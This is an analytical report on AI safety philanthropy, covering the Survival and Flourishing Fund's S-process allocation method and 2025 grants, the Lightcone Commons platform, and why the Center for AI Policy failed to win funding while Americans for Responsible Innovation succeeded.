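Tallinn picks the panel's members, called Recommenders, afresh for each round, and there were twelve in 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was a Recommender in 2024, wrote in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) that the work took three or four meetings of three hours each, with reading, interviews and constant revision in between. Recommenders draw a curve for each applicant they consider, showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The curve can fall but not rise. A Recommender might value a group's first $100,000 highly and anything beyond it at nothing. In 2021 the software offered only a starting value, an end point and a bend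 between them, which made it easier for a group to get its first $100,000 if it asked for $500,000. Mowshowitz thought the newer curves had largely fixed this.

Tallinn also draws curves, which express how much he values letting each Recommender direct another dollar. These determine each Recommender's budget. The software then simulates the Recommenders taking turns giving $1,000 to whichever applicant is the best use of money by their own curves, after counting what everybody has contributed so far. The turns continue until the budgets run out. A simulated extra member, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, also takes part, using the average of the human Recommenders' curves.

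Tallinn can adjust the results at the end. He may also drop a grant that proves too hard to arrange, or fund something the panel did not recommend.

### Two Recommenders and two applicants

Suppose a think tank and a campaign group each ask for $200,000, and Tallinn lets two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, direct $100,000 each. This example leaves out the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The table shows how much good, in points, Ana and Ben each expect a dollar to do.

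| Use of the money | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank, first $50,000 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Think tank, next $150,000 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Campaign group, up to $200,000 | 1 | 9 | 5 |

A committee that used average scores would give the think tank the whole $200,000, because even its last dollar averages 6.5 and the campaign group's average never exceeds 5. Under the S-process, Ana and Ben both start by giving to the think tank, which has $50,000 after 25 turns each. Ben now rates the think tank's next dollar at 5 and the campaign group's first dollar at 9, so he gives his remaining $75,000 to the campaign group. Ana keeps giving to the think tank, which ends with $125,000, and the campaign group ends with $75,000.

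Ana thinks the campaign group is nearly worthless, but she can't stop the grant. Only Tallinn can shrink it, by letting Ben direct less money. If he gave Ana $150,000 to direct and Ben $50,000, the campaign group would get $25,000.

Ben could also do better by being less candid. If he pretended from the start to rate the think tank at 5, Ana would still fund its first $50,000 and he could send all of his $100,000 to the campaigners. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, accepts that people can game the method somewhat, but says that others would notice and that SFF has been unusually good at shutting out those who try.

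The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) acknowledges that the system generally favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited to fund. Recommenders who object to a grant can have the fund note that they disown it. In 2025 they did this for two recipients, Ovelle Bio and Zig Zag Technology, neither of which is an AI policy or campaign group.

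### Matching pledges

From 2025, applicants could also ask for part of their money as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as other donors give. The applicant picks a deadline and a rate between 0.25 and 4. At a rate of 1, each outside dollar brings one from Tallinn. At 0.25 it brings 25 cents. The think tank GovAI took $696,000 of its $756,000 at the lowest rate, so to collect it all it had to raise

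$696,000 ÷ 0.25 = $2,784,000.

Groups had an incentive to accept such terms because the software boosted applicants who opted in. The fund reasoned that the pledge would draw in outside money, and it also wanted its grantees to depend on it less. About $9.7 million, or 28% of the money recommended in 2025, took this form.

### What the 2025 panel chose

Tallinn's fund recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, against an advance estimate of $10 million to $20 million. Six Recommenders sat on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. The fund set up the Freedom Track to give more weight to liberty and the danger of concentrated power, and the Fairness Track to look for ways AI could help the disempowered.

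| Track | Estimate | Recommended in 2025 | Per Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main (6 people) | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.50 million |
| Freedom (3 people) | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.66 million |
| Fairness (3 people) | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.60 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None given | $3.58 million | n/a |

The Freedom Track's total was more than four times the previous year's $3.29 million. The fund gave no reason for the increase, but budgets follow from Tallinn's curves, so he evidently valued what these three people would do with more money. Two of them were Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, and the third chose to stay anonymous.

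The Freedom Track also funded projects outside its theme, so in practice it gave applicants three more chances to find a supporter. When Mowshowitz served on the track in 2024, he asked how much to emphasise the theme and learned that it should count for something but not crowd out everything else. In 2025, applications flagged for freedom, including those also flagged for fairness, received $11.82 million from the whole panel. The Freedom Track alone directed $13.99 million, so at least $2.17 million of its money must have gone to other projects.

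MIRI is the clearest case of a group funded by its enthusiasts. The panel recommended $1,607,000 for it, with $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and $46,000 from the Main Track. It received nothing from the Fairness Track or the Synthetic Mean Recommender. A year earlier, when MIRI was already turning towards public campaigning, it received $54,000, all from the Freedom Track. Mowshowitz's explanation in 2024 was that MIRI needed more than his whole budget and was well enough known to raise money elsewhere.

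The Main Track thought better of MIRI than the lopsided split suggests, though. Two of that track's six members, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, were MIRI's president and chief executive. Recommenders declare their conflicts of interest, and the rest of the panel votes on whether to exclude them from a decision, so these two presumably could not back their own employer. The Synthetic Mean Recommender's zero is also ambiguous. This recommender takes its turns alongside the others, and by the time MIRI had $1.6 million, even an evaluator who liked MIRI might have seen better uses for additional money.

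GovAI's funding followed the opposite pattern. The Synthetic Mean Recommender supplied $431,000 of its $756,000, the Fairness Track $318,000, the Freedom Track $7,000 and the Main Track nothing. Many Recommenders apparently thought well of GovAI, but few put it at the top of their lists.

MIRI had already received $215,000 from Speculators. The remaining $1,392,000 was a one-to-one matching pledge, so MIRI had to raise the same amount from other donors by 31 December 2025 to collect it in full.

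### Policy and campaign groups in the list

The next table groups recipients of at least $500,000 that work mainly on AI policy or on communicating with the public about AI. It uses the same categories as the earlier table of Open Philanthropy's grants and leaves out technical research and biosecurity.

| Kind of recipient | 2025 grants and pledges | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, $1,022,000; Foundation for American Innovation, $777,000; GovAI, $756,000; Oxford China Policy Lab, $719,000; Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, $572,000; Centre for Long-Term Resilience, $565,000 | $4.41 million |
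| Lobbying groups | AI Policy Institute, $1,635,000; Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $772,000; Secure AI Project, $520,000; Encode, $516,000 | $3.44 million |
| Communications | MIRI, $1,607,000; Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, $783,000; Civic AI Security Program, $600,000 | $2.99 million |
| Fellowships | None | $0 |
| Grassroots groups | None | $0 |

Think tanks received 41% of this money, lobbying groups 32% and communications groups 28%. In the sample of Open Philanthropy grants, think tanks received 91% and lobbying and communications groups received nothing. Tallinn's panel spread its money more widely but distributed much less of it. The thirteen recipients got $10.8 million in total, less than the $11.5 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy alone.

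Some of the sorting is debatable. The AI Policy Institute is best known for commissioning opinion polls, which it uses to argue for regulation. Classifying it as a think tank would cut the lobbying row to $1.8 million. The table omits two large recipients, the AI Futures Project ($2,035,000), which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, and Palisade Research ($1,133,000), because they mix research with writing for the public. Putting both under communications would more than double that row. The figure for the Secure AI Project is its Speculation Grant, which exceeded the $383,000 that the panel later recommended.

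None of the four lobbying groups had a matching pledge. More than half of the money in the communications row depended on outside gifts, mostly because of the matching pledge to MIRI. Some think tanks also had pledges, chiefly GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

SFF supported the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, with $518,000 in 2024 and $777,000 in 2025. These grants show how a second funder can matter, because Good Ventures was staying out of some right-of-center policy work in those years.

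Support for a group can vary widely from year to year because the panel changes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $142,000 for the AI Policy Institute and $50,000 for Encode, which began as a student movement. Both received more than ten times as much in 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's support fell from $1,621,000 to $772,000, and the Center for AI Policy, which received $288,000 in 2024, does not appear in the 2025 list. The overall share for lobbying was steadier, with these four groups receiving about 11% of the 2024 round and the four in the table receiving about 10% of the 2025 round.

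More money would probably not have changed that share much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulated how the same panel would have distributed another $15 million. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund would have received $840,000, the Secure AI Project $220,000 and Encode $170,000, together about 8%. MIRI would have gained only $160,000, apparently because its supporters had already given it most of what they thought it could use well.

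No PauseAI group appears in the fund's 2024 or 2025 lists. The fund warns that both are incomplete, because it published "most" of the recommendations and might add others later. The absence is still striking, because a divisive applicant needs the support of only one of about 40 Speculators and then one of twelve Recommenders, a lower bar than at any other large funder. The fund does not publish the names of rejected applicants, so a missing group may have failed to find a supporter at either stage, or it may never have applied.

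The lists also cover only part of Tallinn's giving. He reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that his donations funded $51 million of grants that year. The fund's main round and a smaller one on hardware for verifying how people use AI chips came to about $24 million, less than half that amount. Since 2024 the fund has also had an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications.

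### Who finds a champion

The fund's method rewards enthusiasm, which evaluators need time to develop. Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to judge in 2024. He read most of them only once before deciding that they were unlikely to reach the top of his list. He usually spent no more than an hour on the phone even with promising applicants. He was most confident when someone he trusted was running a project or vouching for it, or when he could check an impressive achievement himself. He agreed that this favoured insiders and said he had no good remedy.

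That is a serious handicap for a grassroots group. Its main asset is hundreds of volunteers, whom a Recommender in California has probably never met, and its successes are hard to check in an hour, whereas a think tank can send a report. However, Mowshowitz deliberately favoured groups that other funders would find hard to understand, which should help unusual applicants if their applications are examined closely.

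By 2026 recommenders faced about 200 proposals, up from about 120. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), a Main Track member named Zach complained that the fund had asked for 30 hours of work when the required tasks took much longer, that the software was full of bugs, and that he had not read a single application in full. He thought several colleagues had drawn curves that didn't match their opinions, especially for matching pledges, whose details the fund explained only at the end. Nobody was responsible for following a grantee from one year to the next. He still estimated that the grants were probably worth more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget.

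Ethan, who runs the company behind the fund, replied that Recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and could divide up the work. He added that Speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May 2026, so not everyone had to wait for the main results. Mowshowitz, who was on the same panel, found the criticisms valid but remained positive about the process overall.

### Tallinn's priorities for 2026 and the limits on advocacy

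Tallinn's guidance for the 2026 round lists restrictions on AI among the things he wants to fund. The fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, with $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track and $2 million to $4 million each for Freedom, Fairness and three new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Self-enhancement includes research on raising human intelligence, which the fund presents as a way for people to keep pace with AI. The fund planned to announce the main results in September 2026 and the others at the end of November.

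Zach reported that the fund had recently tried confusing eligibility policies, some of which were meant to avoid funding a large fraction of "advocacy" projects. He did not define "advocacy", so the policies might have affected lobbying groups, public campaigns or both. Ethan's reply corrected several of Zach's other points but did not address this one. By contrast, the fund invited policy advocacy in its call for the climate round and legislative advocacy in its call for the animal welfare round.

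Eligibility rules matter more here than at an ordinary foundation because nobody has a veto. In the invented example, Ben could get the campaign group funded despite Ana's low opinion of it, but not if a rule had kept it out of the round. The 2026 call also required nonprofit applicants to have charity status or a charity as sponsor. Read strictly, that excludes a 501(c)(4) lobbying group without a charity sponsor, although the 2025 round had funded the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm directly.

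### Lightcone Commons

In mid-2026 Habryka, who had helped build the fund's software, opened a version of the method to any donor giving at least $100,000 a year. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million and planned another every three months. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million, two anonymous donors at least $5 million between them, and the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which both pool gifts from smaller donors, about $2 million each. Together with two small pledges, these came to about $14.3 million, enough to meet Tallinn's condition.

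Moskovitz's share is small compared with the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving's staff expected Good Ventures to supply in 2026. But it makes some of his money available to people his own advisers did not choose, through a platform run by one of his most persistent critics.

Donors rank projects, evaluators or both, and evaluators rank projects. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, one donor might be giving away $4 million and want a campaign to receive up to $100,000 in total, while another is giving away $1 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 four to one, so the larger donor pays $80,000 and the smaller one $20,000. The smaller donor then covers the last $50,000 alone and pays $70,000 in all.

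Several features make the platform better suited to lobbying and campaigning than SFF was in 2026. It accepts applications from 501(c)(4) groups and individuals, and no donor or evaluator can block another's grant. Habryka may, however, refuse to handle a payment through his nonprofit or company. The application has four questions, and applicants do not need a Speculation Grant to get in. Evaluators may ignore fields they know nothing about.

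Donors can still restrict their own money however they like. This only partly addresses the worry Moskovitz expressed in 2024 about answering for whatever his grantees did later, because he can't keep a protest group off the platform, even if none of his money goes to it.

Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct and the platform charges another 3%, so a $1 million grant costs donors up to $1.05 million and pays the evaluator $20,000. The evaluator's fee buys more of an expert's time. It also gives evaluators a reason to recommend what donors already like, because a donor who loses confidence in an evaluator can take the money elsewhere.

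Habryka had confirmed seven evaluators for the first round, with grants due around 23 October 2026. Four of them, Yudkowsky, Soares, Mowshowitz and Habryka, were also on SFF's published list of Speculators. Campaigners these four already support can now approach more donors through them. A group that has never persuaded any of the four would need to persuade one of the other three evaluators, or a donor who reads the applications personally, which Habryka estimates takes about 50 hours to do properly.

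## The Center for AI Policy and Americans for Responsible Innovation

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington lobbying group, ran out of money in 2025 and stopped work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed it in 2024, but other large funders turned it down. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which also started in Washington in 2023, fared much better. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants worth $6 million for ARI and its charity arm, and by 2026 ARI was hiring more lobbyists.

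Both groups were 501(c)(4) organisations that focused on Congress and did not rely on advertising or mass protest. A funder who objected to all lobbying would have refused both, so the difference in their funding is useful evidence of what funders did object to.

### What each group wanted from Congress

The Center wanted a licensing law that would require developers to get approval before releasing very advanced AI systems. Jason Green-Lowe, a former product safety lawyer who ran the Center, described the plan in a May 2025 appeal for donations. Developers would have to submit to private audits, and a small new government office would check the audits and could block a release if an audit was inadequate.

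The Center's model bill, the Responsible AI Act, would also require wholesalers to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter, so that officials knew who was accumulating them. Companies that together caused a catastrophe would share the liability, and groups of victims could sue once their losses reached $1 billion. The government could step in at once if an AI system was escaping human control. Green-Lowe estimated that the bill would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion, less than 1% of the industry's 2025 revenue.

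He did not expect Congress to pass the bill soon. He thought legislators would act after a disaster, or once a mass movement had grown, and he wanted a finished bill and trusted contacts ready for that moment. He argued that in spring 2023 alarmed legislators had been willing to act, but the AI safety movement had no bill to offer them. A group that prepares for a crisis has few results to show before one comes, which made the Center hard for funders to assess.

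ARI's aims were broader and milder than those of the Center for AI Policy. According to its 2024 tax return, republished by the data site Siviq, ARI wants to help policymakers build a framework that protects the public "while continuing to foster innovation". Legis1, a political news service, places it between companies that want light rules and advocates who warn of human extinction. ARI has lobbied on AI funding in the annual budget bills and on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones.

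Green-Lowe accepted this division of labour. The Center also endorsed modest bills, such as those increasing funding for the federal agency that writes voluntary AI standards, but he thought ARI was better placed to get them passed. He wanted the Center to use its freedom to call openly for mandatory rules, which few other groups were doing.

### Money and staff

| | Center for AI Policy | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
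|---|---|---|
| Head | Jason Green-Lowe, lawyer | Brad Carson, former congressman |
| Annual spending | At least $1.6 million needed in 2025 | $2.59 million in 2024 |
| Staff | 10 at its peak, about 6 on average | 8 employees in 2024 |
| Lobbyists | 2 on staff | 2 senior staff and 2 outside firms in 2024 |
| Main known funder | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Open Philanthropy |
| Cash | About $150,000 in May 2025 | About $265,000 at the end of 2024 |
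| Grants promised | None | $3.1 million at the end of 2024 |

Four volunteers with no political experience started the Center in June 2023, and most of them left soon after it made its first professional hires that winter. Green-Lowe found money easy to raise at first. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and he estimated that finding a new employee took about 80 hours, while raising a year's salary for them took one. He hired on that basis and had ten staff by January 2025, but funding then fell by more than half.

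He saw no way to shrink the Center. Two lobbyists already had to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and when the Center had gone without an organiser, congressional staff had asked pointedly which part of the public it represented. The remaining funding prospects were slow or uncertain. One donor had promised money for a charity that the Center was setting up, but the IRS had not finished processing the charity's application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had announced that it would limit how much it gave to 501(c)(4) groups.

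The Center initially had several donors. Impala, a site that compiles nonprofit data, lists its revenue for the 2024 filing year as $673,200, with no funder supplying half or more. Having several donors gave the Center little protection, because most of them changed their minds about funding it at about the same time.

Open Philanthropy's funding let ARI plan much further ahead. Its grant pages, *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* and *Center for Responsible Innovation General Support*, record $3 million over two years for the lobbying group and the same for its charity arm. Much of the lobbying group's share seems to have come through the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) that spent $58.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists ARI second among that year's reported recipients,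 with $2.95 million. If ARI recorded all of that in 2024, the money made up 56% of its $5.24 million revenue for the year.

That revenue figure makes ARI look more financially secure than it was, because accounting rules can count a whole two-year grant as income in the first year. At the end of 2024, ARI had enough cash for about five weeks at that year's average rate of spending, and the Center had enough for about five weeks in May 2025. The important difference was that donors had promised ARI $3.1 million, enough for another 14 months of spending.

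ARI used its money to hire people who already knew Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported $230,000 of lobbying in the third quarter of 2024. Its lobbyists were Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam, who had worked in the White House budget office and for a Senate committee. Siviq lists $463,054 for Calidas's pay and benefits that year, 29% of the Center's minimum annual budget. ARI also paid two lobbying firms $467,500 and spent $6,197 on advertising.

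By early 2026, according to Legis1, Americans for Responsible Innovation had spent $2.81 million on lobbying since April 2024 and had just hired another firm. It also had a political action committee, ARI PAC (2026), which was filing federal election reports by that June.

By 2025 the Center's government relations staff had long experience. One had been legislative director to a Republican congressman, and another had advised a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley on technology. But the Center paid below the market rate, and Green-Lowe wrote that when it tried paying even less in 2024, the applicants had "serious and obvious problems".

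### What they had to show for it

The Center counted 406 meetings with congressional staff in under two years, along with 20 events and 46 news media appearances. Green-Lowe put the movement's spending on the Center at about $2 million, or roughly $4,900 per meeting if it paid only for meetings. The number of meetings measures access, which Congress grants readily. Anticipating this objection, Green-Lowe agreed that offices will humour almost any group once or twice, but wrote that legislative directors and committee lawyers routinely came back to the Center for advice.

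Green-Lowe's best evidence of influence was that three congressional offices accepted the Center's edits to draft bills. The edits strengthened a safety office, kept safety officials financially independent, and gave new powers to an agency able to use them. None of the bills passed, though that Congress passed very few bills of any kind. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because doing so would breach Washington etiquette, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered.

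Other signs of influence were public but smaller. The Center was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which astonished Green-Lowe. The bill would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican whom the Center had endorsed, wrote to AI companies about their security promises in language close to that of the Center's candidate survey. After the Center closed, Tristan Williams, one of its research fellows, judged that nobody really knew how much difference it had made.

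There is little published evidence on ARI's results either. Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, a machine-compiled page, credits ARI with helping to organise a letter against a federal ban on state AI laws. The 260 state legislators who signed it came from all 50 states and were split almost equally between the parties. The Senate rejected such a ban, but so many groups had lobbied against it that no one can say how much ARI contributed to the result.

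ARI had hardly any results when Open Philanthropy first backed it, so that decision could not have relied on them. Siviq's figures imply that ARI spent about $23,000 in 2023. The Center, by contrast, had to show what it had achieved.

### Green-Lowe's argument for advocates

After the refusals, Green-Lowe published a seven-part case for moving money from research to advocacy, collected as *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He was not neutral, since he ran the group that funders had refused and asked for donations in the first part. But most of his argument does not depend on whether the Center deserved a grant.

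He begins with the companies' incentives. An executive who releases a dangerous system early keeps much of the profit and glory, while the public bears most of the harm. Courts do not reliably correct this, because most victims never sue and most of those who do recover little. Car makers once had similar reasons to leave out seat belts. No company wants to slow down alone while its rivals keep going.

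Green-Lowe concludes that somebody with power over the companies has to change those incentives, and he thinks only Congress can do so durably. A new president can cancel the previous one's orders. Companies can break voluntary promises with little consequence, and Green-Lowe cites OpenAI, which he says broke a promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research without any financial penalty. States have fewer resources than the industry, and the federal government can override their laws.

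He also argues that research alone cannot get Congress to act. He estimates that the average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. An academic paper will not reach that aide, so somebody has to turn the idea into a draft law, explain it in person and answer the companies' objections. He lists eleven proposals that researchers had published, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or promoted to legislators.

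The last step of the argument is about how to divide people between research and advocacy. Researchers help mainly by making advocates more effective, so the value of one more researcher depends on how many advocates there are. A surveyor greatly helps a crew of 1,000 builders, but a crew of two needs a third builder more. Green-Lowe counted more than three researchers for every advocate in US AI governance and concluded that the movement had its priorities backwards.

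Many funders would accept his account of the incentives. They are less likely to accept his confidence about the remedy. Open Philanthropy had explained its modest spending on advocacy partly by its uncertainty about which policies would help, whereas Green-Lowe thought the basic case for regulation was settled. He offered some arithmetic. If a law has a 0.1% chance of saving a billion people, and each life is worth a conservative $1 million, the law is worth

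0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $1 trillion,

far more than the roughly $1 billion a year it would cost. The sum shows that a small reduction in risk would be worth paying for. It does not show that the law would reduce the risk, which is what an uncertain funder doubts. A law that gave the most careless developers an advantage could just as easily have a small chance of costing lives.

The comparison with builders also has a weakness. A surveyor's work serves one building site, but a paper can serve hundreds of advocates for years, as well as regulators and companies' safety staff. Research may therefore deserve a larger share than surveying does. Green-Lowe answers that most of the research is too abstract for anyone to use because it seldom comments on a particular law. If he is right, the better remedy may be to make research more practical, which he also wanted.

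### Three researchers for every advocate

To get his ratio, Green-Lowe searched the websites of relevant organisations, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted people by job title. A "policy analyst" or "fellow" counted as a researcher and a "government relations associate" or "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff in proportion to their organisation's work. This gave

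202.5 ÷ 55.75 = 3.6

researchers per advocate, measured in full-time jobs.

He left out the Center's own ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs, and the 22 people at Epoch AI, whose research is mostly about trends in AI itself. Counting all ten of his colleagues as advocates lowers the ratio to 3.1. Counting Epoch's staff as researchers, while still leaving out his colleagues, raises it to 4.0. He also allowed for researchers who lobby on the side. If each of them spends a tenth of their time lobbying and is half as effective as a professional, the ratio falls to about 2.8. None of these changes brings it near one to one, so the imbalance is probably real.

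Green-Lowe did not publish the list behind his number, out of respect for groups that avoid attention, though he offered to show it to people with a specific objection. He also relied on job titles, which are a poor guide at think tanks, where a "fellow" may spend much of the week briefing officials.

Whether the ratio of researchers to advocates is too high depends on how much good an extra person of each kind would do. Suppose researchers and advocates cost the same, and that hiring 1% more of either always raises the field's influence by a fixed percentage, which can differ between the two. The best ratio of researchers to advocates is then the ratio of those percentages. If the percentages are equal, the field should have equal numbers of each. The present mix is best only if 1% more researchers would help 3.6 times as much as 1% more advocates. Funders who are content with the current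 balance should be able to explain why they believe something like that, and none had explained it to Green-Lowe.

### Who decides on the grants

Green-Lowe suspected that funders preferred research because most of their staff had been researchers. He checked the careers of people who worked on AI safety grants at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview. He counted someone as an advocacy expert only if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years, including at least one job persuading others to take a position. He found one person who clearly qualified.

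Five others were borderline, and he counted each as half an expert and half a researcher. Ten more had about a year of political experience, so he gave each of them 15% of an expert's weight. Three of those ten also had a good deal of research experience, and he counted each as half a researcher. Fifteen people were plainly researchers. The totals were

advocacy: 1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5

research: 15 + (5 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.5) = 19

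which gives 3.8 researchers for every advocacy expert. The answer depends heavily on the five borderline cases.

| How the five borderline cases count | Researchers | Advocacy experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half, as Green-Lowe counted them | 19 | 5 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Wholly as advocacy experts | 16.5 | 7.5 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Wholly as researchers | 21.5 | 2.5 | 8.6 to 1 |

Some of these five were vacancies at Longview. The count also leaves out recommenders the Survival and Flourishing Fund does not name. Even so, researchers outnumber advocacy experts by more than two to one under the assumption least favourable to Green-Lowe.

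He concluded more from the count than it can support. He noticed that grantmaking teams had about four researchers for every advocacy expert and that the field had more than three researchers for every advocate, and he inferred that grantmakers were funding people like themselves. The cause could run the other way, because a funder that has already decided research is more useful will hire people who can judge research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund fits his theory a little, since he rated its political expertise above average for an AI safety funder and it gave lobbying groups a larger share of its policy money than Open Philanthropy did. But its method, which lets one enthusiastic evaluator secure a grant, could explain that larger share equally well.

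Funders also take advice from people in Washington. Green-Lowe replied that many of these advisers were young, some on their first congressional fellowship, and that nobody had to record when a funder ignored them. But an anonymous recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund told the Center that he had mostly relied on the opinions of people in Washington.

The count is out of date because Open Philanthropy hired a political expert in April 2025, shortly after it declined to fund the Center, and has since begun building its Washington policy team. If grants to advocates stay small once people with political experience are choosing them, Green-Lowe's explanation will look much weaker.

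### The estimate that advocacy gets under 3%

Williams looked through the grants that AI safety funders publish and found that less than 2% of the money went to direct advocacy, meaning the kind of lobbying that 501(c)(4) groups do. He knew this was too low, since many funders do not report such grants and individual gifts rarely become public. Allowing for that, he was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with AI safety funding gave him a narrower range of 1% to 10%, with a best guess of 2.5%.

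He took total AI safety spending to be about $800 million a year, within a range of $400 million to $2 billion. His best guess therefore implies

2.5% × $800 million = $20 million

a year for direct advocacy. Combining the lowest share with the lowest total gives $4 million, and combining the highest of each gives $300 million. "Under 3%" is therefore a central guess from incomplete records and should not be read as a measurement.

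The $20 million figure is plausible. ARI recorded $5.24 million of revenue in 2024, and the four lobbying groups in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list received $3.4 million. A few more groups of similar size would bring the total close to Williams's guess. However, his definition leaves out public campaigns and research later used to promote a bill, so the share for all forms of advocacy must be higher. Like Green-Lowe, he had a personal interest, having worked at the Center. His wider explanation was that AI safety had more than ten fellowships training researchers and none that led directly into advocacy.

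### Why funders were wary of advocacy

Failed lobbying can leave the cause worse off, whereas a failed research grant usually only wastes money. Williams thought this was a serious reason for caution. He had believed that funders simply disliked advocacy. After talking to people who knew the funding world, he concluded that most would pay for it but set the bar extremely high.

Advocacy could make AI safety one party's cause, so that the other party opposes it automatically. Williams replied that AI was already becoming a political issue and that careful advocates might make the division less severe. The Center had built relationships with offices in both parties, and in April 2025 it rewrote its model bill to suit Republicans by relying more on private auditors and less on officials. Williams's argument is a good reply to funders who want to avoid advocacy altogether, but a weaker one to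 funders who want only very skilful advocates, because a careless advocate would still do damage.

Advocates could also succeed in passing a bad law. According to Williams, Congress fully repeals fewer than one law in a typical two-year session. Green-Lowe gave that durability as a reason to concentrate on Congress, but it also makes mistakes hard to correct. His own bill relied partly on the number of calculations used to train a system, which could soon become an obsolete measure. He answered that the bill created an office to update the thresholds, and that a law that protected people for a few years would still have been worth having. Williams suggested adding an expiry date and asked critics to name the harmful provisions. That is a fair request, because objecting to all durable laws would rule out nearly everything Congress does.

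Funders also worried that weak groups would use up officials' patience and crowd out better ones. Williams thought allies mostly helped each other. His example was Representative Bill Foster, who visited an event where 14 university teams showed congressional staff what AI could do, and who later attended other AI safety events. One congressman's interest is weak evidence, however, and if an aide has only the 20 to 30 minutes a year for AI that Green-Lowe estimated, a poor meeting with one group could easily use up another's chance. Aides who work mainly on AI policy have more time, and the Center tried to see them every quarter.

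Williams argued that anyone who thinks AI could transform society within five years should not put nearly everything into research that takes longer to have an effect. He thought donors with that view had to choose between groups demanding a pause, such as PauseAI, and projects that would probably produce results too late.

### Why they refused the Center

Williams also said the Center had made serious mistakes, and several people who knew the funding world told him these contributed more to its rejection than any general dislike of advocacy. It had hired too fast, put some people in jobs that did not suit them, and lacked technical expertise, and a reorganisation only partly fixed these problems. Staff disagreed about what the Center should do, and two members of the founding team left early.

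The best-known person to leave was Thomas Larsen, a co-founder with many connections in AI safety, who resigned in spring 2024. Green-Lowe said that Larsen had found political change harder than he expected and preferred research and forecasting. Green-Lowe thought funders gave the departure far too much weight. They may have, but Larsen had seen more of the plan than any outside evaluator when he lost faith in it.

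Green-Lowe listed eight funders who had given nothing in 2025. Those eight decisions are weaker evidence than they seem, because some funders took advice from the same people or were influenced by each other's choices. The Long-Term Future Fund had not made a new decision. It had sent a form rejection in March 2024, and when Green-Lowe tried again a year later, his message went into a spam folder.

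Their reasons differed. Longview told the Center that it was doing good work but that Longview's donors had better options. Macroscopic Ventures gave no reason. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that the Center blurred the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might kill everyone, and that it would soften its message to gain influence. Another manager at the fund, who had worked at the Center until February 2024, thought political advocacy in general was unpromising.

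Open Philanthropy's email, which Green-Lowe published, was the most informative. Its staff respected the Center's policy ideas and thought its lobbying record was better than they had first believed, but they still doubted its "political aptitudes" and did not think the record was strong enough. They also said that 501(c)(4) groups faced an "especially high bar", partly because donors get no tax deduction for gifts to them, and that several advocacy groups were now doing excellent work without enough donors to fund them all.

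Green-Lowe objected most to how vague the target was. Nobody had told him how many meetings or accepted edits would have been enough, so he could neither aim for it nor decide that it was out of reach. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants knew the scoring system beforehand. One category offered up to 3 points for enrolling clients in health insurance. He wanted AI funders to publish similar scales, while keeping the right to overrule the scores if they explained why.

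One grantmaker objected that groups would chase the score, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of meetings as well. That would help, but an aide's change of mind is much harder to verify than an insurance enrolment. A Long-Term Future Fund manager had once suggested rating projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A $2 million project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 micro-dooms at $20,000 each. He later decided that such estimates were too unreliable to use and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on judgement.

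### Bias against advocacy, or a preference for moderation?

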